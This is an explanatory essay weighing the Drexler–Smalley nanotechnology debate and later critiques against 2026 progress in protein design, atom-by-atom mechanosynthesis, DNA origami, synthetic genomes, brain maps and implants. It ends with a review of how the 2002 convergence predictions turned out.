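Smalley complained of "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" in a 1997 interview, the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He gave the full argument in 2001 in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, where the subtitle's answer to how soon such robots will arrive is "never". Finney (2001) posted the central passages to a mailing list in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*. Smalley wrote that the bond between two atoms depends on the exact position of all the atoms nearby, so a robot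 that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours, with an arm for each. But the reaction site is only about a nanometre across, and the arms are themselves made of atoms, so they will not all fit. The atom may also stick to the arm that carries it, and then the robot cannot release it in the right place.

Drexler answered in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules, in which the bonds between neighbouring atoms are enough to hold them. Ribosomes also build proteins reliably without fingers. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced the resulting exchange in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

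Drexler was right on this point. The objection about fat and sticky fingers applies only to assemblers that grip every atom separately. Chemists make useful molecules every day without holding each atom in place, and in 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring about every step of a simple organic reaction. The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, cites this experiment among a few in which researchers gained some control over strong bonds.

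Smalley then changed his argument. If the assembler works like a ribosome or an enzyme, he wrote, it needs water and cannot make anything that is unstable in water. Living things make a great variety of things, but they don't make crystals of silicon, steel, copper or titanium. If the assembler works without water, he argued, Drexler had to explain to chemists a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

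Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do what the surrounding liquid does in ordinary chemistry. Keeping molecules apart until they reached the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions. With well-chosen molecules, he expected the devices to perform a million operations per second, as reliably as a digital computer switches.

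In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. During a reaction many atoms move at once, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. Drexler had said that engineers who got the wrong product could change the positions, the molecules or the neighbouring groups, or "choose another synthetic target". Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that work reliably would be anything but "a very, very short list".

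The fabrication premise depends heavily on the length of that list. An engineer who has to choose another target because the first cannot be made is limited by technique rather than imagination. Both men agreed that some reactions would fail but disagreed about how many. Drexler pointed to the many substances that chemists already make in solution or from vapour, including metals, semiconductors and diamond. That range makes a very short list less plausible, but it doesn't show which of those reactions would still work in a machine. Only experiments on one reaction after another could settle the matter.

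They also disagreed about the effects of the debate. Smalley feared that stories of runaway robots would turn the public against nanotechnology, while Drexler thought that calling the machines impossible would leave the United States unprepared for them.

### Richard Jones and the conditions inside a cell

The physicist Richard Jones accepts that advanced molecular machines are possible, but thinks Drexler chose the wrong kind. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argues that engineers cannot simply shrink a familiar machine, because conditions in warm water are so different at the nanoscale.

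One difference is in how objects move through a liquid. The Reynolds number is the ratio of an object's inertia to the drag of the liquid around it. It equals the object's size times its speed times the liquid's density, divided by the liquid's viscosity. For a 100-metre submarine travelling at 10 metres per second, it is about a billion. For a submarine a thousandth of a millimetre long that moves ten times its own length per second, it is about 0.00001. Such a small vessel would stop almost instantly when its engine stopped. Water molecules would also jostle it continually, an effect called Brownian motion, and bend its internal parts. Surface forces are so strong at this scale that it would probably stick to the first thing it touched.

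Cells use the same conditions. Brownian motion carries molecules to where they react, and surface forces hold matching parts together. Jones recommends designs that work "with the grain" in this way, using soft materials that assemble themselves and move by changing shape. He thinks the quickest route is to take working parts out of cells and put them to new uses. Engineers might later apply the same principles to synthetic materials.

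The stiffer an arm is, the less the jostling moves it. Heat makes the arm's tip tremble by a typical distance of √(kT/s), where T is the absolute temperature, s is the arm's stiffness and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres.

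If a placement fails when the tip is more than 0.12 nanometres off in one direction, the stiffer arm fails about four times in a billion. Doubling its stiffness again reduces failures to less than one in 10^16. This sensitivity to stiffness is why Drexler wanted diamond and why his calculated error rates are so low. It also means that a part slightly softer than the calculation assumes can ruin the result.

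*The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, takes up Jones's point that in very small diamond crystals, the outer one or two layers of carbon atoms rearrange into another form. A tiny diamond gear might therefore not keep the shape its designer drew. Drexler's designs cover exposed surfaces with hydrogen, which prevents much of the rearrangement but also rules out some shapes.

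Jones doesn't think Drexler's approach breaks any physical law. He calls it the least likely to deliver results, because moving parts will shake and stick, nobody has much experience with such machines, and no large industry is paying for the research. Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology?* reports that the contents page for his 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum* described tiny medical robots as things that "violate the laws" of nature, a stronger claim than he had made in 2004.

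Most of Jones's argument applies to rigid machines in warm water. Drexler's factory would operate in a vacuum, where no water would jostle the parts, although heat would still make them vibrate. The objection is harder to avoid in medicine because, as Jones notes in his blog post *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, a machine meant to intervene in cells has to work in the same conditions as the cells.

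His alternative also creates problems for the fabrication premise. Soft machines can do only what soft materials do well, and engineers have to find out what that is. If Jones is right, people may get very capable molecular machines and still depend on technique for nearly everything they make.

### The National Research Council's verdict

Congress had asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used to manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, parts come together by random motion and stay together where they fit. The National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that this method works for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. It works less well for complicated objects, because simple self-assembly cannot correct errors and each extra part adds another chance of a fault. Beyond some level of complexity, almost none of the finished objects work.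 Factories and cells avoid this problem by sorting, purifying and checking the parts between stages.

The committee then considered Drexler's larger proposal. It found no physical barrier to patterning matter at the atomic scale, and it described experiments in which researchers removed single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and placed single phosphorus atoms in the gaps. The experiments were slow and very difficult. The committee calculated that factories would reach atomic scale in about 40 years, or around 2046, if the size of the smallest mass-produced features kept halving every five years.

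The committee declined to say whether site-specific chemistry would work at industrial scale. Nobody could reliably predict which reactions such systems would manage, how often they would fail, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. Calculations showed that certain structures would be stable once built, but not how to build them, and in many cases the necessary tools did not exist. The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket, and with studies of space elevators. The examples were well chosen, because a rocket put the first satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has yet built a space elevator.

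Proponents took the verdict as encouragement. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* stresses the recommendation to fund experiments that would test the theory. That is a fair reading, since the committee did recommend this. But the committee's remark about stable structures applies to much more than Drexler's machines. A chemist may know that a molecule can exist and have no idea how to make it, yet the fabrication premise treats these two questions as one.

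### Four limits on craft

Guchet and Legallais object to the premise on philosophical grounds. They draw on ancient Greek ideas about craft, under which four things limit what a maker can do. A builder has to follow the form of a house, meaning the idea of what a house is. A sculptor can carve marble into some shapes but not others. The client decides what the object is for. The maker's own body has limited strength and reach.

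In their view, the American convergence programme treats form and material as if they no longer mattered. At the nanoscale everything seems possible, and matter is treated as passive stuff that can be arranged in any way. The maker's body also plays little part, since nobody handles atoms directly, and some laboratories have added force feedback to their microscopes so that users can feel something. Only purpose is left, and it comes from outside, when governments or ethics committees say what engineers ought not to make.

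This description fits the slogans better than the engineering. Guchet and Legallais partly admit this, saying that many scientists in the field would not recognise themselves in it, because good engineers pay close attention to how materials behave at that scale. Drexler also cares about material. He chose diamond over protein for its stiffness, and his whole case depends on that choice.

Their example, the bioartificial liver, is more persuasive than the general diagnosis. It shows that materials may not behave as a design requires, as happened with the iLite project's gel beads, and how hard it can be to say what the design should be. In 1956, doctors adapted kidney dialysis to remove toxins from the blood of patients with liver failure, and in the 1960s others tried activated charcoal. Both designs were based on the liver's role as a filter. But a liver also makes proteins, converts substances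 into others and stores them, so some doctors connected patients to living animal livers instead.

From the 1970s, engineers put liver cells inside artificial devices. In more recent projects, they copy the liver's structure as closely as they can and expect the functions to follow. When Guchet and Legallais wrote in 2019, no device could drain the bile its liver cells produced. After more than sixty years, engineers were still revising their view of what they had to build.

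The iLite engineers have no general rule for how a liver forms, so they adopt a provisional one from a computer model, compare the results with experiments and correct it step by step. Guchet and Legallais suspect that even the doctors may not know exactly what performance the device should have. The team planned to test it first in rats, because cells are scarce and expensive, and so had to find manufacturers willing to supply miniature versions of existing blood-treatment components. If the rat trials succeed, the team will have to repeat them in larger animals. The immediate goal is only to keep a patient stable until a transplant.

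None of this proves that an artificial liver is impossible. Works in Progress quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that if the laws of physics permit something, only "not knowing how" can prevent it. Those laws permit livers, since every healthy embryo grows one. The beads, the cells and the missing rule may all be gaps in present knowledge, and people have filled many such gaps before.

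Deutsch's principle is a good reply to anyone who says that engineers will never be able to make a liver. It gives little support to the premise that fabrication could come to depend on imagination alone, because the principle still requires knowing how to make a thing, and that knowledge is technique.

### Specifying as a technique

Even a perfect factory would need instructions. Foresight Institute's *Working with Nanotechnology*, a chapter from the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future* by Drexler and his co-authors, describes a fictional molecular factory called Desert Rose, a small business that receives an urgent order after an earthquake. The Red Cross sends software with the specifications for the emergency equipment, and the owner checks it meticulously before he starts. The owners usually buy or rent designs, or customers send their own. Even in this story, where building is easy, someone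 still has to design the products.

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. Describing it with just one bit per atom would take 50 billion times as much information as Feynman estimated for all the books in the world. Real specifications have to be far shorter, so they repeat standard parts, as a crystal repeats one small pattern. Somebody still has to choose the parts and work out how they will behave together.

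Choosing is difficult because there are so many candidates. A protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 kinds possible at each position, could have any of about 10^130 sequences, most of which are useless for any given job. This difficulty held back protein designers in the 1980s. AI programs now do part of the choosing, at least for proteins.

Perhaps machines will do all the technical work of making things. A person would describe a wish in ordinary words, and a program would turn it into a specification a factory could carry out. The person would need only imagination, much as someone who buys a phone today needs only to want one and be able to pay. The technique would still exist inside the program, and that technique would have limits. If the program could not predict how a new drug behaves in the body, somebody would have to make the drug and test it.

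Much depends on what "imagine" means. Anyone can imagine a pill that stops Alzheimer's disease, but no factory can make one from a description of what it should do. A factory might well be able to make the pill if someone imagined its full structure and had good reason to think it would work, but that person would already have done most of a chemist's work.

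## How far design outruns making in 2026: molecules, genomes and brains

Proteins come closest to being objects that people can order by describing what they should do. Choosing the amino acid sequence, the problem that held back protein designers in the 1980s, is now partly solved. For some jobs, AI programs can propose a sequence, and a laboratory can find out within weeks whether it works.

### Proteins to order

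These programs grew out of structure prediction. A protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines the shape it folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biochemists used to find each shape by experiments that often took months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments did. DeepMind had trained it on roughly 170,000 measured structures. The network compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two positions tend to change together, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such hints into a three-dimensional model. By 2022 DeepMind had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

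Design goes in the other direction, from a desired function to a sequence. Designers most often attempt binding, in which a protein attaches to a chosen spot on another protein, as an antibody does. The designer supplies the target's structure. One program proposes a shape that would fit against it and a sequence that should fold into that shape, and a structure predictor then estimates whether the sequence would fold that way. Most candidates fail this check. Biologists get cells to produce some of the remaining proteins and measure how strongly those proteins bind.

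Older methods judged candidates by approximate formulas for physical forces, and *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* puts their success rates at generally below 1 percent or 0.01 percent, depending on the target. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (Bradford, Hutchings and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 100 percent for BindCraft, a free program built on AlphaFold. *BoltzGen* describes tests of a newer program on nine targets unlike any protein whose bound structure was known. Laboratories tested at most 15 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) per target and found strong binders for about two-thirds of the targets.

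A strong binder here is one that works at nanomolar concentrations. If K is the concentration at which a binder occupies half of its target molecules, then at a concentration c it occupies a share of c/(c + K). At 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K of 1 nanomolar occupies 91 percent of its target. In another BoltzGen test, researchers found 7 binders among 29 short protein chains, called peptides, but the best had a K of 3,500 nanomolar. At 10 nanomolar it would occupy 0.3 percent of its target, so a design can count as a success and still bind very weakly.

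The success rates also have different denominators. The two-thirds figure is a share of targets, and a target counts as a success if just one nanobody in fifteen works. *ProteoCraft* (2026) counts individual designs, and reports that four of nine nanobodies bound a receptor for interferon, an immune signal. But the nine included only designs that cells produced in sufficient amounts.

The size of the molecule also seems to affect whether people can design a binder for PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to hold off immune cells. The strongest binders in *ProteoCraft* were small proteins that attach to PD-L1. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* describes an attempt to target PD-L1 with short peptides, which are easier to manufacture. BindCraft produced good peptides for two other sites, but none that detectably bound PD-L1.

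Binding is also unusually easy to specify because a single number describes it. Besides binding its target, a medicine must leave thousands of other proteins alone, survive in the blood, reach the right tissue and avoid clumping, which a designed protein may do by sticking to copies of itself. Enzymes are harder to design than binders because an enzyme has to hold a molecule through several stages of a reaction. Making proteins has become routine, but predicting their properties other than shape and binding is still difficult.

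### Placing atoms by machine

Cells build proteins only from amino acids, but Drexler wanted a machine that would press many kinds of reactive molecules into chosen positions. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done something close to this on a very small scale, with funding from the Canadian government and a company that prints banknotes. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. Freitas and Merkle, who defended Drexler's approach in their 2004 survey, are co-authors.

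Their instrument is a variant of the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which maps a surface by measuring the tiny current that crosses the gap between the surface and a sharp tip. Users rarely know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026) shows an electron-microscope picture of a mangled tip that had nevertheless moved single caesium atoms precisely. When a tip stops working, users usually push it into the surface and hope that a better end forms.

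The CBN team had already found a way round this problem in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). They hold a flat silicon chip above a surface dotted with identical tall molecules, and each molecule serves as a tip whose structure they know. A molecule can also take an atom from the chip or leave one there. In that earlier work the team repeatedly removed hydrogen atoms. In 2026 they added carbon, in four steps:

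1. The operator knocks two hydrogen atoms off the chip with voltage pulses, which leaves two silicon atoms ready to form bonds.
2. The operator removes an iodine atom that caps the molecule, exposing a pair of carbon atoms.
3. With the current off, the machine brings chip and molecule together repeatedly, going 50 picometres (0.05 nanometres) deeper each time, and takes an image after each increase in depth.
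4. When the carbon has bonded to the silicon, the machine pulls the two sides apart. The bond that held the carbon to the molecule breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.

The team repeated the process at neighbouring sites to make a pattern of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also placed a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported on silicon before. Of the 351 attempts, 93 percent gave the intended product, with rates between 84 and 97 percent depending on the step. In nine of the failures, the molecule took a hydrogen atom from the chip instead of depositing its carbon.

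This is good evidence against Smalley's claim that pressing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. Here it usually gave the right one, though only for a few related reactions, on carefully prepared silicon, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. On silicon without the hydrogen layer and the prepared sites, the same molecules give a wide range of products. The list of reliable reactions is short but growing, and each one takes a lot of work. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication*, by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, adds placing and removing single silicon atoms. For the carbon transfer, a simple calculation puts the strengths of the two competing bonds within about 1 percent of each other, too close to predict which would break.

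Errors limit the size of what the method can build. Making two four-carbon chains side by side takes four transfers, and multiplying their success rates gives a 70 percent chance that all four work. At 93 percent per transfer, a hundred transfers in a row would all succeed about once in a thousand tries. Operators can see a failure in the next image and move to a fresh site, which helps with small patterns. An object as large as Drexler's billion-atom replicator would require a way of repairing mistakes, or an error rate many millions of times lower.

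Cowie and colleagues give no building speed in their main text, but their procedure takes an image after every small approach, so it is very far from a million atoms per second. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of the pace. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, the team trained a program to drag carbon monoxide molecules across copper with an STM tip at 0.5 to 5 nanometres per second. Moving one molecule 10 nanometres takes 2 to 20 seconds at those speeds, and the microscope then has to scan the area again.

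The finished pattern had 37 molecules. People had to step in when the tip changed, which they noticed because molecules began to move the wrong way. The molecules only rest on the copper, so arranging them is much easier than forming strong bonds. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) identifies building time and the dependence on expert operators as the whole field's fundamental problem.

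Automation should help with both. Alonso Perez and colleagues point to earlier machines that automatically carried out many thousands of atomic moves, but argue that Drexler's nanofactory would need far more than ways of moving atoms. A machine would also have to interpret its images, select its next step and correct its errors. In their own attempts to deposit copper atoms from a tip, an unbroken run of single atoms "tends to be the exception rather than the norm", because clumps often come off instead. Other groups have deposited single atoms much more reliably, over hundreds of transfers.

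Bradford and colleagues, publishing the day after the date on the CBN paper, judged that there had been "little success" in producing working machines of the kind Drexler envisaged, while biological machines had advanced. That still seems right, since CBN's result is the closest thing to molecular manufacturing that 2026 has produced, and it consists of a few carbon atoms on a chip, with no moving parts.

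### Letting DNA fold itself

DNA origami doesn't control individual atoms, but it produces enormous numbers of copies. A designer starts with one long DNA strand and works out a set of short "staple" strands, each of which matches two distant parts of the long one and pulls them together. When a technician heats the strands in salt water and lets them cool, they fold into the designed shape. Designers use software for much of the detailed work, including choosing the staples.

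A single piece of DNA origami is usually about 100 nanometres across. In *Optimising DNA origami assembly by reducing off-target interactions*, researchers made the same tetrahedron from several different sequences, cooling each mixture over 75 minutes. With the best sequence, 74.8 percent of the objects folded well, while the worst produced objects too misshapen for anyone to sort reliably. The shape and the laboratory method were the same, so most of the difference came from the specified sequence.

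A milligram of such objects contains roughly a hundred trillion copies, more than any scanning tip could make. But a milligram is also about the amount researchers order to test a possible medicine. *Reusing excess staple oligonucleotides for economical production of DNA origami* reports that the cost of the staples, especially chemically modified ones, has held back medical use.

Yields drop sharply when designers join many pieces. *The polyhedral structure underlying programmable self-assembly* (2025) estimates that only 0.2 percent of the material in one experiment formed the intended rings. The links between pieces were flexible, and some structures grew past their target. The National Research Council warned in 2006 that simple self-assembly would run into this problem as objects became more complex.

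A method called crisscross assembly partly avoids this problem. Designers build with long slats that cross one another, so each slat has to bind several others before it stays in place. *DNA Nanotechnology for Superradiance* (2025) reports that the resulting structures can reach 2 micrometres, about the length of a bacterium. A large design may use hundreds of different slats, and any of them may stick to the wrong partner. *A computational framework for designing micron-scale crisscross DNA megastructures* describes a program that tries many assignments of binding sequences and keeps those with the fewest unwanted matches. Without the program, the largest designs would form at negligible yields. Better design has therefore widened the range of things people can make, as the fabrication premise predicts, but only using DNA and whatever they can attach to it.

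### Writing and editing genomes

A genome is much longer than any origami strand, and it has to keep a cell alive. The largest one that people have rebuilt is that of baker's yeast, with about 12 million DNA letters in 16 chromosomes. An international group led by the geneticist Jef Boeke began planning the work around 2006, published the first complete synthetic chromosome in 2014 and finished the last in January 2025. The designers followed the natural genome closely, but they removed some repetitive stretches, moved one class of genes to an extra chromosome, and added thousands of sites where researchers can later shuffle the DNA.

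Even these cautious changes had unforeseen effects. Yeast with a new chromosome often grew poorly, and the teams had to swap sections back and forth to find the fault. In the last chromosome, some of the markers the builders had inserted to track their work disturbed important genes nearby. The chromosomes also have to be combined in one cell, and in 2023 the group reported a strain with seven and a half synthetic chromosomes, slightly more than half its genome. The work took nearly twenty years because writing DNA was slow and the design contained errors that the teams could find only by testing it in living cells.

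Researchers have since rewritten bacterial genomes more extensively. In 2025 Wesley Robertson, Jason Chin and colleagues in Cambridge reported a strain of *E. coli* with more than 100,000 changes across the 4 million letters of its genome. The changes free several three-letter "words" of the genetic code for new uses. The strain lives, though it grows much more slowly than ordinary *E. coli*.

Chin also leads the Synthetic Human Genome project, which the Wellcome Trust started in June 2025 with £10 million over five years. The human genome is about 250 times as long as the yeast genome. The project first aims to develop the tools and then make a single human chromosome, and its leaders expect a whole genome to take decades.

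All these genomes are edited versions of natural ones. Later in 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues in California reported complete genomes that an AI model had written for small viruses that infect only bacteria. Each was about 5,400 letters long, and a yeast genome is more than two thousand times as long. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 gave working viruses. That 5 percent success rate is remarkable because many single errors in such a genome are fatal, but the model had learned from many natural genomes, and the team used a well-known virus as its template.

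Treating a disease may require changing only one letter of DNA. KJ Muldoon was born in Philadelphia in August 2024 with a faulty liver enzyme that let ammonia build up in his blood, a condition that kills about half the affected babies in early infancy. Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues designed a gene editor for KJ's particular mutation and gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after the diagnosis. They spent much of that time manufacturing the editor and testing it in cells, mice and monkeys. After three doses, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine. The doctors did not take a liver sample, which would have been risky, so nobody knows how many cells the treatment corrected.

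The specification was about as short as it could be. The editor could be delivered because the tiny fat particles that carried it tend to collect in the liver. For a mutation that acts mainly in the brain or the heart, a team could design an equally exact correction and still have no good way of getting it into enough cells. A result in one patient is also weak evidence of how often the method will work.

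### Maps and models of brains

Running a brain model requires only a computer, so nearly all the difficulty is in describing the brain. The most detailed part of the description so far is the connectome, a map of which nerve cells connect to which. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes and use AI to follow each cell from slice to slice. People then correct the AI's mistakes.

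The FlyWire project published the map of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 nerve cells and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where cells pass signals. Correcting the map alone took some 33 person-years. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, after about nine years of work. That map contains more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, but people have fully checked the tracing of only a small share of the cells. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 nerve cells while the mouse watched videos.

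The images of that cubic millimetre fill about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is more than a million times as large, so images at the same detail would fill around 2 zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes). Storage may be the easier part of the problem, because even a complete map would leave out much of what makes a brain work. An image of a synapse gives only a rough idea of its strength. The images also do not show how readily each cell fires, how the connections change with learning, or how chemicals that drift between cells alter the cells' behaviour.

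The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists published their wiring in 1986, but nobody has a model that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's nerve cells one at a time and watched how the signals spread. The wiring map predicted the results poorly, partly because some signals travelled outside the synapses.

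A map can still be very useful for particular behaviours. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple model of the whole fly brain using only the connections between cells and the type of signal each cell sends. When they activated the cells that taste sugar, the model correctly identified cells that the fly needs to start feeding, and about 90 percent of the predictions they could check against experiments were right. The model gives every cell the same electrical properties, does not learn, and has no activity until somebody stimulates it.

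In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the fly brain model to a simulated fly body that walks, grooms and feeds. Engineers had built the limb controllers separately, and the brain model mostly selects among them. This is real progress, but it is hard to say how much of the behaviour comes from the brain's wiring.

Another approach hardly uses the wiring. Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues, whose mice included the one from the MICrONS project, trained a neural network on recordings of brain activity. In 2025 they reported that it could predict how the visual cortex would respond to new videos and to kinds of image it had not been trained on. Such a model can accurately predict the kinds of response it learned from without describing the tissue well enough for anyone to rebuild it.

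### People with implanted interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces use a far smaller part of the brain's activity. Electrodes pick up signals from a patch of brain, and a program learns which patterns go with which intended movements or speech sounds. Between 1998 and the end of 2023, researchers tried them in 67 people. The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people* quotes the neuroscientist Mariska Vansteensel's estimate that the number had reached about 150 by mid-2026. This year China became the first country to approve such a device for medical use.

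Casey Harrell, who has the paralysing nerve disease ALS, has spoken through a brain implant for more than three years. Its software turns brain signals into speech sounds, then reads the words out in a copy of Harrell's earlier voice. Nicholas Card and colleagues, who developed the system, reported in 2024 that it got about 97 percent of words right. Most other people with brain implants of this kind have spinal injuries and use them to control a cursor. One of the seven people who received a Neuralink implant in London in late 2025 is a medical student who can now use a computer and phone by thought, according to UCLH's *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (2026).

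Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. In late November 2026 it announced that American regulators had allowed it to start the country's first pivotal trial of such an implant, one whose results could support an application to sell it. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the device is still experimental and does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech. In June, a competitor, Paradromics (2026), announced the first implant in its own study of speech and computer control.

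Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million nerve cells in the brain. That is enough to move a cursor because the electrodes sit where many cells help plan hand movements, and because the user and the program adapt to each other. It is far too few to read a person's thoughts in general. Some implants in people with ALS have stopped working, and nobody yet knows why. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the groups studied are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete.

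Kurzweil, who expected nanobots to connect brains to computers, became an adviser in September 2026 to Subsense, a company that plans to use nanoparticles instead. Users would inhale the particles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would use them to stimulate nerve cells or read the cells' activity. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company has done some experiments on mice and shown a non-working cap. Any product is years away, so the plan adds nothing yet to the evidence.

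### Where the limit has moved

The table lists these cases. Their success rates measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the cases.

| Case | What people built | What worked | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein binders | Nanobodies for nine new targets | Strong binders for about two-thirds of targets | Weeks per round of tests | Predicting anything beyond binding |
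| Atoms placed by machine | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms | 84–97% of transfers | Many images per transfer | Speed and accumulated errors |
| DNA origami, one piece | Tetrahedra | 75% with the best sequence | 75 minutes for all copies | Choice of sequence, cost |
| DNA origami, many pieces | Rings | About 0.2% | Not comparable | Pieces that bind wrongly |
| Virus genomes written by AI | Genomes of about 5,400 letters | 16 of about 300 | Not comparable | Knowing which texts will work |
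| Yeast genome | 16 chromosomes, 12 million letters | All 16, after repairs | Nearly 20 years | Slow writing, unforeseen effects |
| Personalised gene editing | A one-letter correction in liver cells | One patient improved | 6 months | Delivery to other organs |
| Mouse brain map | 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre | Map only, partly checked | About 9 years | Information the images lack |
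| Brain interfaces | Implants in about 150 people | Cursor control, speech for a few | 28 years since the first | Few electrodes, uncertain lifespan |

For protein binders and small DNA shapes, the hardest of the four questions about making is now whether anyone can specify the object. A laboratory can produce nearly any candidate, and most failures come from choosing a poor one. Larger genomes are still hard both to specify and to build. Machine placement of atoms is limited by technique, since anyone can write down the positions of 18 carbon atoms but only a few laboratories in the world could put them there. Brain interfaces are also limited by technique. Brain models would be fairly easy to run if somebody had a specification for one, but nobody does.

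Making has become easy mainly where living things already do it. Designers of proteins rely on ribosomes, designers of origami on the pairing of DNA letters, and KJ's doctors on the liver's tendency to absorb fat particles. The gains therefore carry over poorly to steel, diamond or anything else that cells don't make. This pattern fits Jones's advice to work with the way matter behaves at the nanoscale better than it fits Drexler's plan, although CBN's results make Drexler's plan look less hopeless than it did in 2006.

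Even protein design needs experimental data as well as imagination. Design programs work well because crystallographers and other experimenters have been depositing measured structures in a public archive since 1971. Nobody has a comparable archive of how whole cells respond to changes in their genomes, or how entire brains respond to stimulation, and filling one would take a very large number of experiments.

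## How the dated predictions turned out

In their 2002 report, the editors Roco and Bainbridge listed twenty visions and wrote that, with the right decisions and investments, any of them "could be achieved within 20 years' time", or by 2022. Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions since 1990, and many of those dates have also passed. *Carried Away with Convergence*, an early critique in The New Atlantis, likened the 2002 report to a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000.

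### An "if" and a "could"

Read literally, the editors' sentence is almost impossible to prove false. If a vision fails, they can answer that governments made the wrong decisions, or that they wrote "could" rather than "would", so even the right decisions guaranteed nothing. A vision that comes true is only weak evidence for the sentence, because it may have come true for other reasons. For example, technology companies developed smartwatches to sell to consumers, and would probably have done so without any workshop on convergence.

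The editors made their predictions conditional on funding but did not say how much, so it is hard to tell whether the condition was fully met. They asked for a national programme on converging technologies. The US government never set one up as such, but it has spent more than 40 billion dollars on nanotechnology since 2001 and has funded a large programme of brain research since 2013, so it met at least part of the condition.

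The editors gave all twenty visions the same twenty years, which implied that none was far harder than the rest. The outcomes show whether they were right, whatever one thinks of the funding.

### Eight of the twenty visions

| Vision of 2002 | End of 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics research borrows from natural language processing | Met | Met |
| Wearable sensors make everyone more aware of their health | Mostly met | Mostly met |
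| People communicate across barriers of language | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Robots and software agents become far more useful | Partly met | Met for software |
| People control genetics, with wide ethical consensus | Partly met | Partly met |
| Engineers build with materials that have exactly the desired properties | Not met | Not met |
| Brain-machine interfaces transform factory work | Not met | Not met |
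| Space resources bring in profits | Not met | Not met |

The clearest success is the prediction about natural language processing, the branch of computing that handles human languages. The AI model that wrote working virus genomes in 2025 had learned by predicting the next letter of DNA, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next piece of a sentence. But the editors were extending a trend they could see, since geneticists were already borrowing methods from language processing before 2002. In 1997 Chris Burge and Samuel Karlin published GENSCAN, a program that finds genes with a statistical method that engineers had long used to recognise speech.

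Wearable sensors arrived on time, but they did not reach "every person", which the report had also predicted. Lovedeep Dhingra and colleagues found that about 29 percent of American adults used a wearable device in 2019 and 2020, but only 18 percent of adults with cardiovascular disease did, though they might have gained more from one. Americans have been able to buy a continuous glucose monitor without a prescription since 2024.

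By 2024 Google Translate covered more than 240 languages, and some earphones now translate a conversation as people speak. The report also expected people to cooperate across cultures and professions, but translation software helps much less with that. Petersen and colleagues found that brain scientists increasingly combine fields without working with people from other departments.

In 2022 the most familiar software agents were voice assistants that set timers and often misunderstood questions. In 2026 people give AI agents hours of programming work at a time. Robots have improved much less. The editors expected agents to become useful by working on principles compatible with human goals and personality. Most of the improvement came instead from training large neural networks on human writing, and researchers are still trying to make agents' goals compatible with human ones.

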